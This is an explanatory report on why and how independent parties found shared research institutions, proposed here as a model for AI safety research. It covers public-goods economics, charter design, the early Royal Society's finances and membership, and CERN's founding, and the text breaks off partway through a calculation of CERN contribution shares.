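# Founding and governing shared research institutions for AI safety: the precedents, the proposals and the conditions for success

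## What a shared, chartered research institution is

A shared research institution is one that several independent parties found, fund or govern together. The parties may be states, competing companies, universities or individual scientists. Its charter is the founding document that sets out its purpose, its powers and how it is governed. A charter can be a royal grant, a treaty between states, or the articles and bylaws of a private association. The Royal Society of London had a royal charter by the 1660s, and CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, was established by a treaty in the 1950s. Researchers, governments and AI companies have recently proposed similar bodies for AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure and reduce the harm they can do. A few such bodies already exist.

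A company laboratory that publishes its papers does not count as shared in this sense, because one owner sets its budget and agenda. A grant programme through which several governments fund separate teams does not count either, because it creates no common body that does its own work.

### Why independent parties found one

A state or a large company that wants research can often pay for its own. Sole ownership is also simpler, because the owner has no partners to consult.

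The most obvious reason to share a research institution is cost. The Council of the European Union created a legal form for shared research facilities in *Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2009), observing that such facilities were becoming so complex and expensive that they were often beyond the reach of a single member state, or even a continent.

Parties hesitate to pay for research even when it would plainly be worth the cost. Economists explain this with the idea of a public good, something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can stop others from using. A published method for detecting a dangerous flaw in an AI model comes close to this. In the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett worked out when such goods are supplied across borders. Invented figures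 make his central case easiest to follow.

Suppose that five countries are considering a laboratory that costs 100 million euros a year, and that its published results would be worth 40, 35, 25, 15 and 10 million a year to them. None of the five would build it alone, since even the keenest would spend 100 million to receive 40. Yet the results are worth 125 million in all, so the five together would come out 25 million ahead. If each pays four-fifths of what the results are worth to it, the shares are 32, 28, 20, 12 and 8 million. These add up to exactly 100, and every country gains. In general terms, with C for the cost and B₁ for the largest single benefit, the condition is

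B₁ < C < B₁ + B₂ + … + B_N.

The smallest country has a reason to stay out. The other four would still receive 115 million in benefits for a cost of 100 million, so they may well go ahead without it. It could then free-ride, gaining 10 million without paying instead of a net 2 million. The country with the most to gain cannot free-ride, because the others' benefits come to only 85 million and they would not go ahead without it. Every country also has a motive to understate what the results are worth to it if its share of the cost depends on that value.

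A government can solve this problem within a state by taxing everyone, but no authority can tax all states, and Barrett concluded that members must have their own reasons to keep any arrangement between them. He thought countries would probably supply the good in cases like the one above, provided they coordinated their payments. A single large facility, which either exists or does not, is also easier to agree on than a good that each country can supply in slightly smaller amounts.

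Companies face a version of the same problem. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons they tend to spend too little on research. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure against its failure. The information it produces is hard to own, because a buyer cannot judge its worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. Society would also gain most if the information were given away, since it costs little to pass on, but then the producer would earn nothing from it. The shortfall is worst for basic research, whose only use is in further research. The remedies Arrow mentioned include research institutes financed by industry, government and philanthropy.

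This argument supports funding from outside the market more strongly than it supports any particular institution, because ordinary government grants can also pay for research that the market neglects. Arrow added that whoever provides such funding must decide, without profit figures as a guide, how much to spend and how to get value for it.

The remaining reason is trust. A company has an interest in declaring its own product safe, and a competitor or rival government has an interest in declaring it dangerous. In an essay on applying the CERN model to AI, Chatham House, a London policy institute, reported the argument that a publicly funded international body could better keep commercial motives out of safety research. It also warned that large technology firms might capture such a body because they have more resources and expertise. Joint control helps when parties with opposed interests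 each have a vote and none can dictate a finding, but it helps much less if they all depend on one member for money or data.

### AI safety research and who does it

More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on what the field should work on. Their summary, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, covers technical work on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, and leaves policy research aside. It divides the work into three areas:

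- Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a system could give substantial help to someone planning a cyberattack.
- Development research looks for ways to specify what a system should do, to build it accordingly, and to verify that the result meets the specification.
- Control research covers monitoring and intervention once a system is in use, and also society's ability to withstand what goes wrong.

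The contributors are fairly representative of the people who do this work. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Others work at government AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which test advanced models and study their risks. The rest include staff of non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, and researchers at universities including Berkeley and Tsinghua. All contributed as individuals and did not commit their employers.

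Resources in AI safety research are very unequal. According to *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an online essay on how the field might organise itself, large companies hold most of the infrastructure and do much of their work on state-of-the-art models, with growing secrecy, while small organisations and independent researchers have far fewer resources. The most capable models of their time are called frontier models, and what outsiders may do with them is called model access.

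How much access a researcher needs depends on the work. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, noted that researchers can test a model's abilities, or try to provoke harmful behaviour from it, by sending it queries. Studying a model's internal mechanisms requires its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its behaviour, though perhaps not those of the newest model. A shared institution could pool its members' computing power, staff, test methods and findings, but access to frontier models would have to come from the companies that own them.

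It is partly an open question whether the public-goods argument fits this field. Ho and colleagues suggested that safety, as a public good, may be underfunded by default. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory work is probably in short supply because AI safety research has high initial costs and its benefits spill over to others. But according to the paper, nobody knows how much of the research still needed is exploratory and how much is gradual improvement, which companies have more reason to fund themselves.

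Many harms from AI fall on people who are neither the maker nor the customer, as when someone uses a system to produce intimate images of another person without consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure that leaves companies with too little incentive to invest in reducing harm. This problem is separate from spillovers and would remain even if a company could keep every discovery to itself.

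Underinvestment in safety may, however, be a problem mainly among companies that make AI models, rather than those that build products on them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled one company that supplies a language model to several competing product firms. Competition generally led the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier might invest too little, because it was not fully paid for the value its safety work created. These results are theoretical, and Tsoy did not measure actual spending.

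Those companies also compete with each other, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that this can drive development ahead of safeguards. It proposes joint safety research as one way to reduce the risk. Song and colleagues pointed to results that developers would gain from sharing even with rivals, such as risk thresholds and some verification methods, and compared them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Other results will be harder to share because they are dual-use, meaning that they serve both a protective purpose and a competitive or harmful one. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product.

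### Legal forms

Founders who decide to share research have several legal forms to choose from.

| Form | What it is | Usual charter |
|---|---|---|
| Learned society | A self-governing association of researchers who elect one another, meet and publish | Royal grant or articles of association |
| Treaty organisation | A body that states create by agreement, with its own standing in international law | Treaty or convention |
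| Research consortium | A body through which competing firms pay jointly for research whose results they share | Membership agreement and bylaws |
| Jointly funded non-profit | A private body without shareholders that draws on several funders and answers to its own board | Articles of incorporation and bylaws |
| Government institute | A public body that one government funds and directs | Statute or ministerial decision |

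This report includes government institutes because several governments can link their institutes and divide the work among them, although a government institute on its own is not a shared institution.

Some bodies fall between these forms. A European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), a legal form that the Council of the European Union created in 2009, has states and intergovernmental organisations as members, much as a treaty organisation does. But the European Commission sets up each ERIC by a decision that gives it legal personality without a new treaty. An ERIC can own property and sign contracts in every EU member state.

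### What a charter settles

The 2009 regulation can also serve as a checklist, because it lists what the statutes of every ERIC must contain. They must name the members and the body's tasks, and set out voting rights, the duty to contribute to a balanced budget, and the powers of each governing organ. They must also include rules on intellectual property, data and the publication of results, and state the body's duration and the procedure for winding it up.

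Most charters begin with the institution's purpose. This clause helps prevent mission drift, the gradual departure of an institution from what it was founded to do, but how well it does so depends on who can change it. The members of an ERIC can change its tasks only with the Commission's approval. An ERIC may run limited commercial activities, provided that they are closely related to its main task, do not endanger that task, and appear separately in the accounts.

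Votes and money are harder to settle because each affects the other. A charter can give every member one vote, or give more votes to those who pay more. The contribution scale, the rule for dividing the shared budget, can be based on national income or expected benefit, or it can split the budget equally. Members may also pay with an in-kind contribution of equipment, staff or services, and must then agree on who decides what it is worth. The *Statutes of CERIC ERIC* (2024) is the charter of a consortium, and its preamble names the governments of Austria, the Czech Republic, Italy, Romania, Serbia and Slovenia. The charter puts the formula for annual cash payments in an annex.

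The founders' interests over ownership and publication can conflict with the institution's purpose. If the research is a public good, everyone should have the results at once, but members who have paid for it may want a head start over those who have not. For AI, Ho and colleagues suggested a compromise in which the institution would publish whatever bears on safety and let member states jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

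The clauses on entry and exit become important when a member leaves or threatens to. In the example of the five countries, the laboratory can survive the loss of the smallest member but not of the largest, so a charter that allows withdrawal at short notice lets the largest member pressure the others by threatening to leave. CERIC-ERIC's statutes have separate articles on withdrawal, members that fail to meet their obligations, the conditions of dissolution, and the settlement of assets afterwards.

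### Three meanings of success

People who call such an institution a success may mean that it survived, that it produced good research, or that it did what its founders wanted.

Survival is the easiest measure to establish and the least informative. A body can last for decades by moving to whatever work attracts money, and one that closes on schedule because it has finished its task has not failed.

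The signs of good research are that other researchers rely on the results and that no one has had to retract them. Even excellent research doesn't show that the institution made a difference, because its members might have done the same work separately. The evidence is usually weakest on what would have happened without the institution.

It is hard to judge a body by its founders' aims, because the charter gives only the version of those aims that all the founders could sign. A government may have joined for prestige, or a company to keep regulators at a distance. Founders can also get what they wanted from a body that was not worth having. Barrett made a related point about public goods in general, that supplying one counts as a success only if its benefit to the world exceeds its cost.

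### Questions for every case

A seventeenth-century learned society, a physics laboratory and an association of AI companies seem to have little in common, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each.

- Who founded the institution, and what did they hope to gain that they could not get alone?
- What legal form did they choose, and what did the charter fix?
- Who paid, by what rule, and what happened when someone stopped?
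- Who decided on the research programme, the budget and the appointment of the director, and could the largest payer overrule the rest?
- What did the members actually share (equipment, staff, data, results or access to one another's technology), and what did they hold back?
- What went wrong, and in which of the three senses did the institution succeed all the same?

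## The Royal Society and its charter, 1660 to 1700

The Royal Society of London began as a club of physicians, scholars and courtiers who met weekly to watch and discuss experiments. In 1662 Charles II made it a corporation by royal charter, which allowed it to act in law as one person and to continue after its first members died. The Charity Commission's *Governing document* entry for the Society still lists the charters of 1662, 1663 and 1669, which makes the charter seem a natural explanation for the Society's survival. Historians have used its surviving early minutes and account books to establish who paid, who attended and who did the work.

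### From private clubs to a corporation

The mathematician John Wallis dated the Royal Society's origins to about 1645, during the English civil wars. In a letter reprinted in the Society's *Record* (1897), he described a group in London that met on a fixed day each week, paid a weekly contribution towards experiments, and avoided theology and politics. They discussed the circulation of the blood, the moons of Jupiter and whether a vacuum could exist. Around 1648 Wallis, the clergyman John Wilkins and a few others moved to Oxford and started meetings there, while the rest carried on in London. *Natural Knowledge, Inc* (Moxham, 2019) reports research suggesting that Wallis stressed the London origins to weaken a faction he associated with Oxford.

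The Oxford group was the closer model in having written rules. *The Setting up of the Royal Society* (Hunter, 2010) describes the rules it adopted in 1651, which provided for regular meetings, admission by majority vote, a list of members and subscriptions to pay for experiments. The London group met at Gresham College, which offered public lectures in the City, until soldiers took over the building in about 1658. Meetings resumed in 1660, the year the monarchy returned.

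On 28 November 1660 twelve men stayed behind at Gresham College after an astronomy lecture by Christopher Wren. They included Wilkins, the chemist Robert Boyle and the courtier Sir Robert Moray. They discussed founding a "college" for experimental learning and agreed to meet every Wednesday. Each would pay ten shillings on joining and then a shilling a week, whether he came or not. They also listed about forty others who might join.

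A week later Moray, who had great influence with the king, brought word from court that Charles approved. On 12 December the group fixed its membership at 55 and settled its election rules. Nobody could be elected on the day he was proposed, at least 21 members had to be present, and a candidate needed two-thirds of the votes in a secret ballot. Barons and men of higher rank could join without a ballot and did not count towards the limit. The group now had a subscription, officers, election rules and a minute book, nineteen months before it had a charter.

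In October 1661 Moray and Sir Paul Neile thanked the king for his favourable response to a petition for incorporation, and Charles offered to become a member. The first charter passed the Great Seal on 15 July 1662. It left out some privileges the members wanted and was vague about the quorums for decisions and elections, so they obtained a second on 22 April 1663. Hunter gives the cost as £35 10s for the first and £53 7s 8d for the second, together about what 34 members owed in annual subscriptions.

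### What the charter contained

The charter of 1663 has governed the Society ever since. It allowed the Society to own property, receive bequests, employ staff, and sue and be sued. It also set up a council of 21, including the president, and required ten of them to give up their seats each St Andrew's Day. The Society's members, known as Fellows, elected the council, president, treasurer and two secretaries, and voted on new members. But according to the Royal Society's archive catalogue, only the president and council could make the Society's statutes, so ordinary Fellows could change the rules only by changing the council.

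Other clauses let the Society write freely about science to scholars abroad, dissect the bodies of executed criminals, and appoint its own printers. The printing clause was unusual because it allowed the Society to license books without asking church or state authorities.

Chartered corporations were familiar in London. They included trade guilds, trading companies and the College of Physicians, and most of them controlled an occupation. A guild bound apprentices, enforced standards and could charge people for the right to practise its trade. The Royal Society had a corporation's rights, but it had no monopoly and few duties. Nobody needed its permission to carry out an experiment, so it lacked a corporation's usual source of income.

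The founders had hoped for more than the charter gave them. Moxham analysed two early drafts, written by the physicians George Ent and William Croone. The drafts gave the Society the profits from its members' inventions and every privilege of the Oxford and Cambridge colleges except the right to award degrees. They also required anyone who patented a machine to deposit a specimen or description with the Society, and allowed noblemen among the Fellows to attend the council and vote.

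None of this reached the final text in full. Moxham thinks the founders gave way because inventors, guilds and universities would have objected, though he has to infer their reasons from what was in the drafts but not the charter. The drafts also committed the Society to Francis Bacon's scientific method, in which experiments and observations had to come before theories. The charter's wording is looser and refers to encouraging philosophical studies, especially those based on experiment.

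Even the privileges that survived were worth less in practice than on paper. The Society chose its printers, John Martyn and James Allestry, from the London book trade's guild, the Stationers' Company, and largely accepted the guild's view of who owned a book. John Evelyn's *Sylva*, a book on forest trees, sold well, but Evelyn complained that the Society had not received the profits. In 1686 the council ordered the printing of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, the founding work of classical mechanics, and the astronomer Edmond Halley agreed to pay for it himself.

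### Subscriptions and arrears

The charter came without an endowment. In the early 1660s the Fellows still expected one, and they suggested sources of revenue to the king, many of them chosen to cost him as little as possible. They proposed, for example, taking over royal monopolies that had never made money, presumably because they believed men of science could make them profitable. Charles made two grants. The first, from the settlement of Irish land in 1663, produced nothing. The second, Chelsea College, involved the Society in nearly twenty years of legal disputes before the crown bought the property back in 1682.

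The Society therefore depended on its members for money. The subscription of a shilling a week came to £2 12s a year, and by September 1662 the admission fee had risen from ten shillings to forty, or £5 for a peer. Hunter (1976), in *The Social Basis and Changing Fortunes of an Early Scientific Institution*, used the treasurers' accounts to trace how much of this the Fellows actually paid.

| Year | Total due | Unpaid | Share unpaid |
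|---|---|---|---|
| 1666 | £866 | £625 | 72% |
| 1668 | £1,102 | £847 | 77% |
| 1672 | £1,957 | £1,818 | 93% |

These shares overstate how many Fellows defaulted in any one year. The Society had 228 members in 1669, up from 131 in 1663, and a full year's subscriptions from all of them would have come to only about £593. The larger totals must include debts from earlier years, and Hunter found that the clerks sometimes kept charging men who had died or resigned. The money received is a better guide, at about £241 in 1666, £255 in 1668 and £139 in 1672.

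Attendance also fell. The annual election needed a quorum of 31 Fellows. Turnout for it peaked in 1668, then fell to 42 in 1674 and 33 in 1678. Ordinary meetings in the 1670s usually drew about twenty people, but one went ahead with six, and in 1674 the Society missed four meetings in a row. The Society recruited an average of more than twenty Fellows a year in the 1660s, but in 1670 it elected only two, both foreigners. Hunter counted 117 members who showed some activity before the plague of 1665, about 90 in 1672 and 82 in 1680. The true figures were probably somewhat higher, because he relied mainly on the minutes, which seldom name people who only listened.

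The trouble arose partly because the Society had admitted many people who cared little for science. It wanted eminent names on its annual printed membership list, so it admitted privy councillors and peers without scrutiny. Science was also fashionable at court for a while. A Fellow who lost interest could stop paying and stay on the list, which is the free-rider problem that the previous section described among states. The council could threaten to expel him, but if it expelled a duke, it would lose an eminent name from its list.

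The council tried persuasion first. From 1673 to 1675 Sir William Petty, one of the founders, led a campaign that required Fellows to settle their debts, sign a legally binding promise to pay, and either present an experiment or pay for someone else to present one. About sixty had signed by January 1675. The Society collected several large debts and the papers improved, but within a few years payments and papers had both worsened again. The Society did not remove members in large numbers until 1682 and 1685, when it removed more than sixty in all. From 1682 the council also had to consider whether a candidate was likely to be useful before allowing his election.

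Hunter found that at best about two-thirds of the most active Fellows paid regularly, and at worst about half. Some were formally exempt, and the council tended to overlook the debts of others. Men who contributed little to the discussions were in effect paying for those who did the research. The arrangement was sensible, but it made the Society depend on the goodwill of its least committed members.

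### The research institute that was never built

The founders had wanted to do research together, at a scale that one man could not afford. Experiments sometimes needed equipment costing tens of pounds, and one of the Society's papers argued that the estates of a few men would not be enough. At first, members did do research together at their meetings. At one in September 1662, Jonathan Goddard had members suck water into a glass to measure how much air their lungs could hold, Boyle showed a puppy he had preserved in liquid through the summer, and members discussed whether trees have sexes.

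In 1664 the council divided the work among eight committees, for subjects such as chemistry, astronomy and the history of trades. It put every Fellow, including several who were not in England, on at least one committee, and assigned 69 to the one on mechanical inventions. The committees soon lapsed.

Henry Oldenburg, one of the secretaries, wanted a permanent home for the Society with a laboratory, an observatory and lodgings for staff, and in 1667 the Society began to raise money for one near the Strand. Henry Howard, later Duke of Norfolk, promised the land, Evelyn offered 50,000 bricks, and Wren and Robert Hooke drew up plans. But only 26 of more than 200 Fellows, including Howard and Evelyn, promised anything. The pledges of money came to £1,075, about half of what Wren thought necessary to begin, and the Society never collected them. The legal title to the site was in doubt, and some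 Fellows did not want a college. The diarist Samuel Pepys, who pledged £40, feared that the appeal would spoil the Society because "it breeds faction and ill-will".

The Society had planned a research staff but acquired only one regular curator of experiments. Hooke, previously Boyle's assistant, took the post in 1662 and prepared demonstrations for the weekly meetings. The council promised him £80 a year. When the merchant Sir John Cutler endowed a lectureship for Hooke in 1664, the council counted this personal gift towards the £80, and in January 1665 it confirmed his post with £30 a year and lodgings. Other curators served temporarily. Nehemiah Grew, for instance, studied plant anatomy in the early 1670s on a special subscription of £50 a year.

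With so few staff, the Society came to spend more of its meetings hearing about research than doing it. In 1664 it spent about as much time on its own experiments as on reports of other people's, and roughly as much again on letters. By 1680 it spent six times as much time hearing results as producing them. The organisers repeatedly tried to reverse this. Hunter, however, argues that judging research suited the Society better than doing it. It weighed rival observations of the 1665 comet by astronomers in Danzig and Paris, and it gave the Dutch microscopist Antoni van Leeuwenhoek a place to publish nearly everything he found.

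### A secretary's private journal

Much of this work went through Oldenburg, a German living in London who wrote to scholars across Europe on the Society's behalf. In 1665 he began publishing the news he received in a journal, *Philosophical Transactions*. Moxham's *Authors, Editors and Newsmongers* dates the first issue to late February, a few weeks after the *Journal des sçavans* first appeared in Paris.

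The Society licensed the journal but did not own it. The University of St Andrews' *History of Phil Trans* calls it Oldenburg's "personal venture", and he used the proceeds to supplement a small salary. When the plague interrupted the Society's meetings in the summer of 1665, the Society's printers stopped work on the journal. They seem to have argued that the Society could not issue a licence unless it was meeting in London, and they may have hoped for better terms. Moray, who was in Oxford, arranged for the next issues to appear there under the university's licence.

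For nearly ninety years, formal responsibility for the journal, the Society's best-known product, lay with each successive secretary rather than with the Society. The council took it over in the middle of the eighteenth century and set up a committee to choose the papers. Yet Oldenburg could hardly have produced the journal without the Society. He told his correspondents that he had read their letters to the Fellows, and the chance of a hearing there gave them a reason to write. The Society also depended on Oldenburg. In 1667 the government held him in the Tower of London on suspicion of treason, and the Society did not meet from May to October.

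### Paris and Florence

The Académie des sciences in Paris shows what else the Royal Society's founders might have tried. Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert set it up in 1666, drawing on a circle of scholars that had met at a patron's house. The crown paid a small number of researchers to work there and could tell them what to work on. They carried out investigations jointly and published some of the results in the academy's name. This was much nearer to the institute that Oldenburg wanted. It ran on the king's money for decades before the crown gave it detailed written regulations in 1699. The academy didn't have to collect a shilling a week from its members, as the Royal Society did, but it depended on the minister's favour and the state of the royal finances.

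The Accademia del Cimento in Florence had neither a charter nor a regular income. Prince Leopoldo de' Medici, brother of the Grand Duke of Tuscany, brought together able experimenters in 1657 and supplied what they needed. Ten years later they published a volume of their experiments without saying who had done which. In the same year Leopoldo became a cardinal and turned to other business, and the mathematician Giovanni Borelli, one of the academy's leading members, left the city. The meetings ended. The members had quarrelled, so a charter might not have kept them together, but they had no elected officers or common property with which to continue after their patron lost interest.

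### How much the charter explains

The London club already operated like an institution before the king incorporated it, and the charter did not make its members pay or attend. The Fellows may have doubted that the charter guaranteed the Society's future. In 1665 they obtained a fourteen-year patent on several inventions for the Society's benefit, and registered it in the name of their treasurer, Abraham Hill. Moxham suggests that they may have expected Hill and his heirs to outlast the Society. According to the *Record*, the Oxford group survived without a charter until 1690, meeting at irregular intervals.

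The strongest evidence in the charter's favour comes from the 1670s, when the Society came closest to collapse. Wilkins died in 1672, Moray in 1673, Goddard in 1675 and Oldenburg in 1677, and the long-serving president, Viscount Brouncker, then withdrew almost entirely. Such losses could easily have ended an informal group, but the Society had to hold an election every year with at least 31 Fellows present. In 1673 Brouncker told the council that its first task was to keep enough members for that, and the council went through the list name by name to find them. The charter also kept the Society's property together while its leaders changed, and its royal name still attracted people. William Musgrave, a scientist in Oxford, wrote in 1684 that election had made him "one of the same body" with learned men, nobles and princes.

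Hunter credits a core of thirty to fifty supporters with keeping the Society running. They served on the council, filled the offices and often stayed for decades, and new recruits such as Halley revived the group in the late 1670s. Of the 551 Fellows elected by November 1700, more than 350 were at most slightly active. The charter was good value at less than £90 for both versions. It gave the committed minority offices to fill and rules for replacing one another, but it could not make Fellows take part.

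By 1700 the Society had survived and had helped to publish some of the most important science of the century, but it had not become the research institute that its founders planned. In one sense its mission had drifted, but the charter did not need to change, because the purpose of promoting natural knowledge covered judging and publishing research as well as doing it. The precise programme in the drafts would have been harder to set aside. In 1713 Queen Anne ordered the Society to assess patents for mechanical inventions, a power that the founders had sought three times in the 1660s. The Fellows did not refuse, but the order had no effect.

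## CERN, a laboratory founded by treaty

In 1953 twelve European states signed a treaty that founded the European Organization for Nuclear Research and obliged its members to pay for a laboratory, something the Royal Society's founders never raised the money for. The organization is known as CERN, from the French name of the council that planned it. Physicists at its laboratory near Geneva study the smallest constituents of matter with particle accelerators. These machines drive particles such as protons to very high speeds so that physicists can observe what happens when they collide.

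### Lausanne and Florence

A new accelerator in California began to produce discoveries in 1947, and by about 1950 no European government seemed willing to pay for comparable equipment. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) describes how physicists turned to diplomats for help. Lew Kowarski, a physicist, took part in the early talks and later directed one of the planning groups. By his account, the scientists learned to work with diplomats at the United Nations, which had called them in as experts on the control of atomic energy.

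One of these diplomats was François de Rose of France. He recalled in the CERN Courier that the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer had told him research would soon cost more than any one European country could afford. Early in 1950 de Rose and the physicist Francis Perrin toured European capitals to promote a joint laboratory. They found support in Italy, Denmark and Switzerland, but less enthusiasm elsewhere. In an interview that CERN has republished, de Rose said the tour failed, partly because a prominent Communist, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, headed France's atomic energy commission.

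By then the idea had been public for a few weeks. In December 1949 the European Cultural Conference met in Lausanne, and Raoul Dautry, the atomic energy commission's administrator, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie. De Broglie proposed a laboratory with more money than any national one, but he did not say what it should study. His example of a successful international laboratory was the bureau of weights and measures near Paris. Dautry himself argued for atomic research. According to a newspaper report reproduced in Today in Science History's *An Atom Institute Urged for Europe*, he said no single country could bring Europe up to American standards.

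In June 1950 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, held its general conference in Florence. Isidor Rabi, a Nobel prize-winning physicist in the American delegation, persuaded the conference to pass a resolution authorising UNESCO's director-general to help set up regional research centres. The resolution mentioned neither physics nor Europe, but The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950) reported that Rabi wanted a nuclear physics laboratory in Western Europe, with an accelerator. UNESCO would only help to start the laboratory.

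### Planning before the governments committed themselves

Pierre Auger, a French physicist who directed UNESCO's work in the natural sciences, was responsible for acting on the resolution. He had authority but little money. A meeting in Geneva in December 1950 led Italy, France and Belgium to pledge about $10,000.

Auger chose physicists as personal consultants who reported to him, whereas governments planning a joint body usually appointed official experts from the start. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi helped him find people who knew what their own countries would accept. Kowarski called the procedure deliberately unorthodox. It let the scientists work out a detailed plan before any government had to take a position on it.

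The consultants first met in May 1951. They proposed an accelerator as powerful as any in the world, and a smaller one of a proven type that could start operating sooner. They also proposed a provisional organisation to spend 12 to 18 months on planning, at a cost of $200,000 to $250,000. Its members would receive all the plans, estimates and drawings, so even a government that later dropped out would get something useful for its money.

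UNESCO invited all its European members to a conference in Paris in December 1951, but the Eastern European countries did not respond. On 15 February 1952, in Geneva, eleven governments signed the agreement that set up the provisional council. Because it required so little money, enough of them ratified it within three months for it to take effect. Amaldi became secretary-general, and four groups planned the large accelerator, the small accelerator, the laboratory and the theoretical work. The senior staff worked part-time and lived in seven different countries.

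### Geneva, and fifteen months without a treaty in force

Copenhagen, Geneva, Arnhem in the Netherlands and Longjumeau near Paris all offered to host the laboratory. The council met in Amsterdam in October 1952 to choose between them. Nikhef (2024), the Dutch institute for particle physics, recounts that all four sites met the technical requirements, so the decision was political. The Dutch delegate Jan Hendrik Bannier later called it an "amazing battle". Denmark withdrew first, and the council chose Geneva, in a neutral country that already hosted many international bodies. Some people in Geneva objected, so the local authorities campaigned for the laboratory, and more than 70% of voters supported it in a referendum.

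Delegates signed CERN's founding convention in Paris on 1 July 1953. It would enter into force once seven states had ratified it, provided that they included Switzerland and together carried at least 75% of the costs. Britain and France were each due to pay 23.84%. If either had stayed out, every other state except Greece would have had to ratify for the convention to take effect.

The organisers did not wait for ratification, which took until 29 September 1954. They hired staff and brought the large accelerator's designers to Geneva, and builders began excavating the site in May 1954. By September CERN had 120 staff and had spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs since May 1952. Much of this would have been wasted if the parliaments had refused to ratify. Kowarski thought the leaders would hardly have agreed that they were gambling, but the scientists who left secure jobs for Geneva had only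 a "moral commitment" to rely on. Amaldi was solely responsible for everything the organisation owned from the convention's entry into force until the new Council met eight days later.

### The dispute over who founded it

CERN's official timeline starts with de Broglie's message, followed by Rabi's resolution and the conferences of governments. The signatories of the 1952 agreement gave Rabi the credit. On the day they signed, they sent him a message, now in CERN's archive, about the project he had "fathered at Florence".

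Later accounts give more weight to officials and national interests. The historian John Krige (Physics Today, 2004) examined Rabi's move as an act of American foreign policy. Rabi had the State Department's authorisation, and he explicitly included West Germany, which was not yet a member of UNESCO. The American government wanted to rebuild West Germany inside European institutions that would limit its freedom to rearm. It also expected to benefit from basic research done in Europe while it wanted its own physicists back at work on weapons. Krige added that CERN could be a place to find out discreetly what foreign scientists were capable of. His evidence was a State Department report on scientific exchange in general, which shows a possible motive but not that this happened at CERN.

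Two readers objected in *CERN's Early History Revisited*. Schopper (2005) drew on his experience as a former director-general to argue that Rabi had essentially summed up two earlier initiatives. One came from politicians and the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont, who told Schopper that he considered himself a founding father. Khan (2005) traced the idea to Amaldi's 1946 visit to the United States. In the same exchange, Krige (2005) agreed that many people deserved credit and said that he had only wanted to bring out Rabi's foreign policy aims.

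Krige had already covered the European side in a scholarly history of CERN, written with three co-authors. National science foundations paid for that project and CERN provided offices, according to *Arguments pro and contra the European laboratory in the participating countries* (2010). In *Blazing the Trail to CERN, 1949-54*, a review of the history's first volume, Westfall praised it for tracing several independent initiatives, of which Dautry's and Rabi's were particularly influential. Pestre, one of Krige's co-authors, attributed CERN's success partly to "scientific administrators", who understood both research and government, in *L'organisation européenne pour la recherche nucléaire (CERN)* (1984).

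The boldest revision is an online essay by Seifert, who labels it "~propaganda" and says it is based on about twenty hours of research. He writes that de Broglie did little beyond lending his name and that Amaldi did most of the work. The first claim fits the record, since de Broglie did not attend the Lausanne conference, but the second undervalues Auger, who recruited the consultants and ran the UNESCO office. Seifert also suggests that CERN may have delayed French nuclear weapons by two to ten years. Krige's article does not support this. Krige writes that Rabi opposed including a nuclear reactor because governments would then guard their own interests and refuse to cooperate.

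The famous physicists drew attention to the idea, but neither the message nor the resolution contained a plan or a budget. Auger, Amaldi and a few officials produced both between 1951 and 1954. American policy partly explains why the US government resisted them so little.

### What the convention laid down

The UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960) reproduces the original text, which limits CERN to "nuclear research of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. CERN may have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. These duties bind the organisation rather than its members. Member states agreed to exchange scientific information, but each could withhold what it considered sensitive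 for its security.

The convention was also unusually specific about what members would fund. It named two accelerators, one to reach more than 10 gigaelectronvolts (GeV, a unit of particle energy) and one to reach about 0.6 GeV. These formed the basic programme, which every member had to fund. The Council could add a supplementary programme, but only states that chose to pay for it could take part.

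Each member could send two delegates to the Council and had one vote. The required majority depended on the decision.

| Decision | Votes needed under the 1953 text |
|---|---|
| Most matters, including the annual budget | A simple majority of the states present and voting |
| The contribution scale, the choice or dismissal of the director, a supplementary programme, expulsion of a member that breaks its obligations | Two-thirds of all member states |
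| Admission of a state that had not taken part in the provisional council | All member states |
| Changes to the convention | Written acceptance by every member state |

The director attended Council meetings but could not vote. Neither he nor his staff could take instructions from any government.

Several clauses dealt with free-riding. A state that joined after 1954 had to pay towards what the others had already spent on construction, so it gained little by waiting. The rules on debt were also stricter than the Royal Society's had been. A state whose debts to CERN exceeded its dues for the current year and the year before lost its vote, unless two-thirds of the members excused it for reasons beyond its control.

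No member could leave in the first seven years, the period covered by the original cost estimate. After that, a member had to give only three months' notice to leave at the end of a year. If membership fell below five, CERN would have to dissolve.

### What Britain and Greece owed

The delegates annexed a fixed scale of contributions to the convention, which applied until 1956. Britain and France paid 23.84% each, West Germany 17.70%, Italy 10.20% and Greece, the smallest payer, 0.97%. The identical British and French shares suggest that the delegates bargained over the figures as well as calculating them. From 1957 the scale followed each country's average national income over three years, and the Council revised it every three years. No state had to pay more than 25% of the cost of the basic programme.

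In early 1953 the planners estimated that the first seven years would cost 130 million Swiss francs. If the annexed scale had applied throughout, the two countries at its extremes would have owed

- Britain: 0.2384 × 130 million = about 31 million francs
- Greece: 0.0097 × 130 million = about 1.3 million francs

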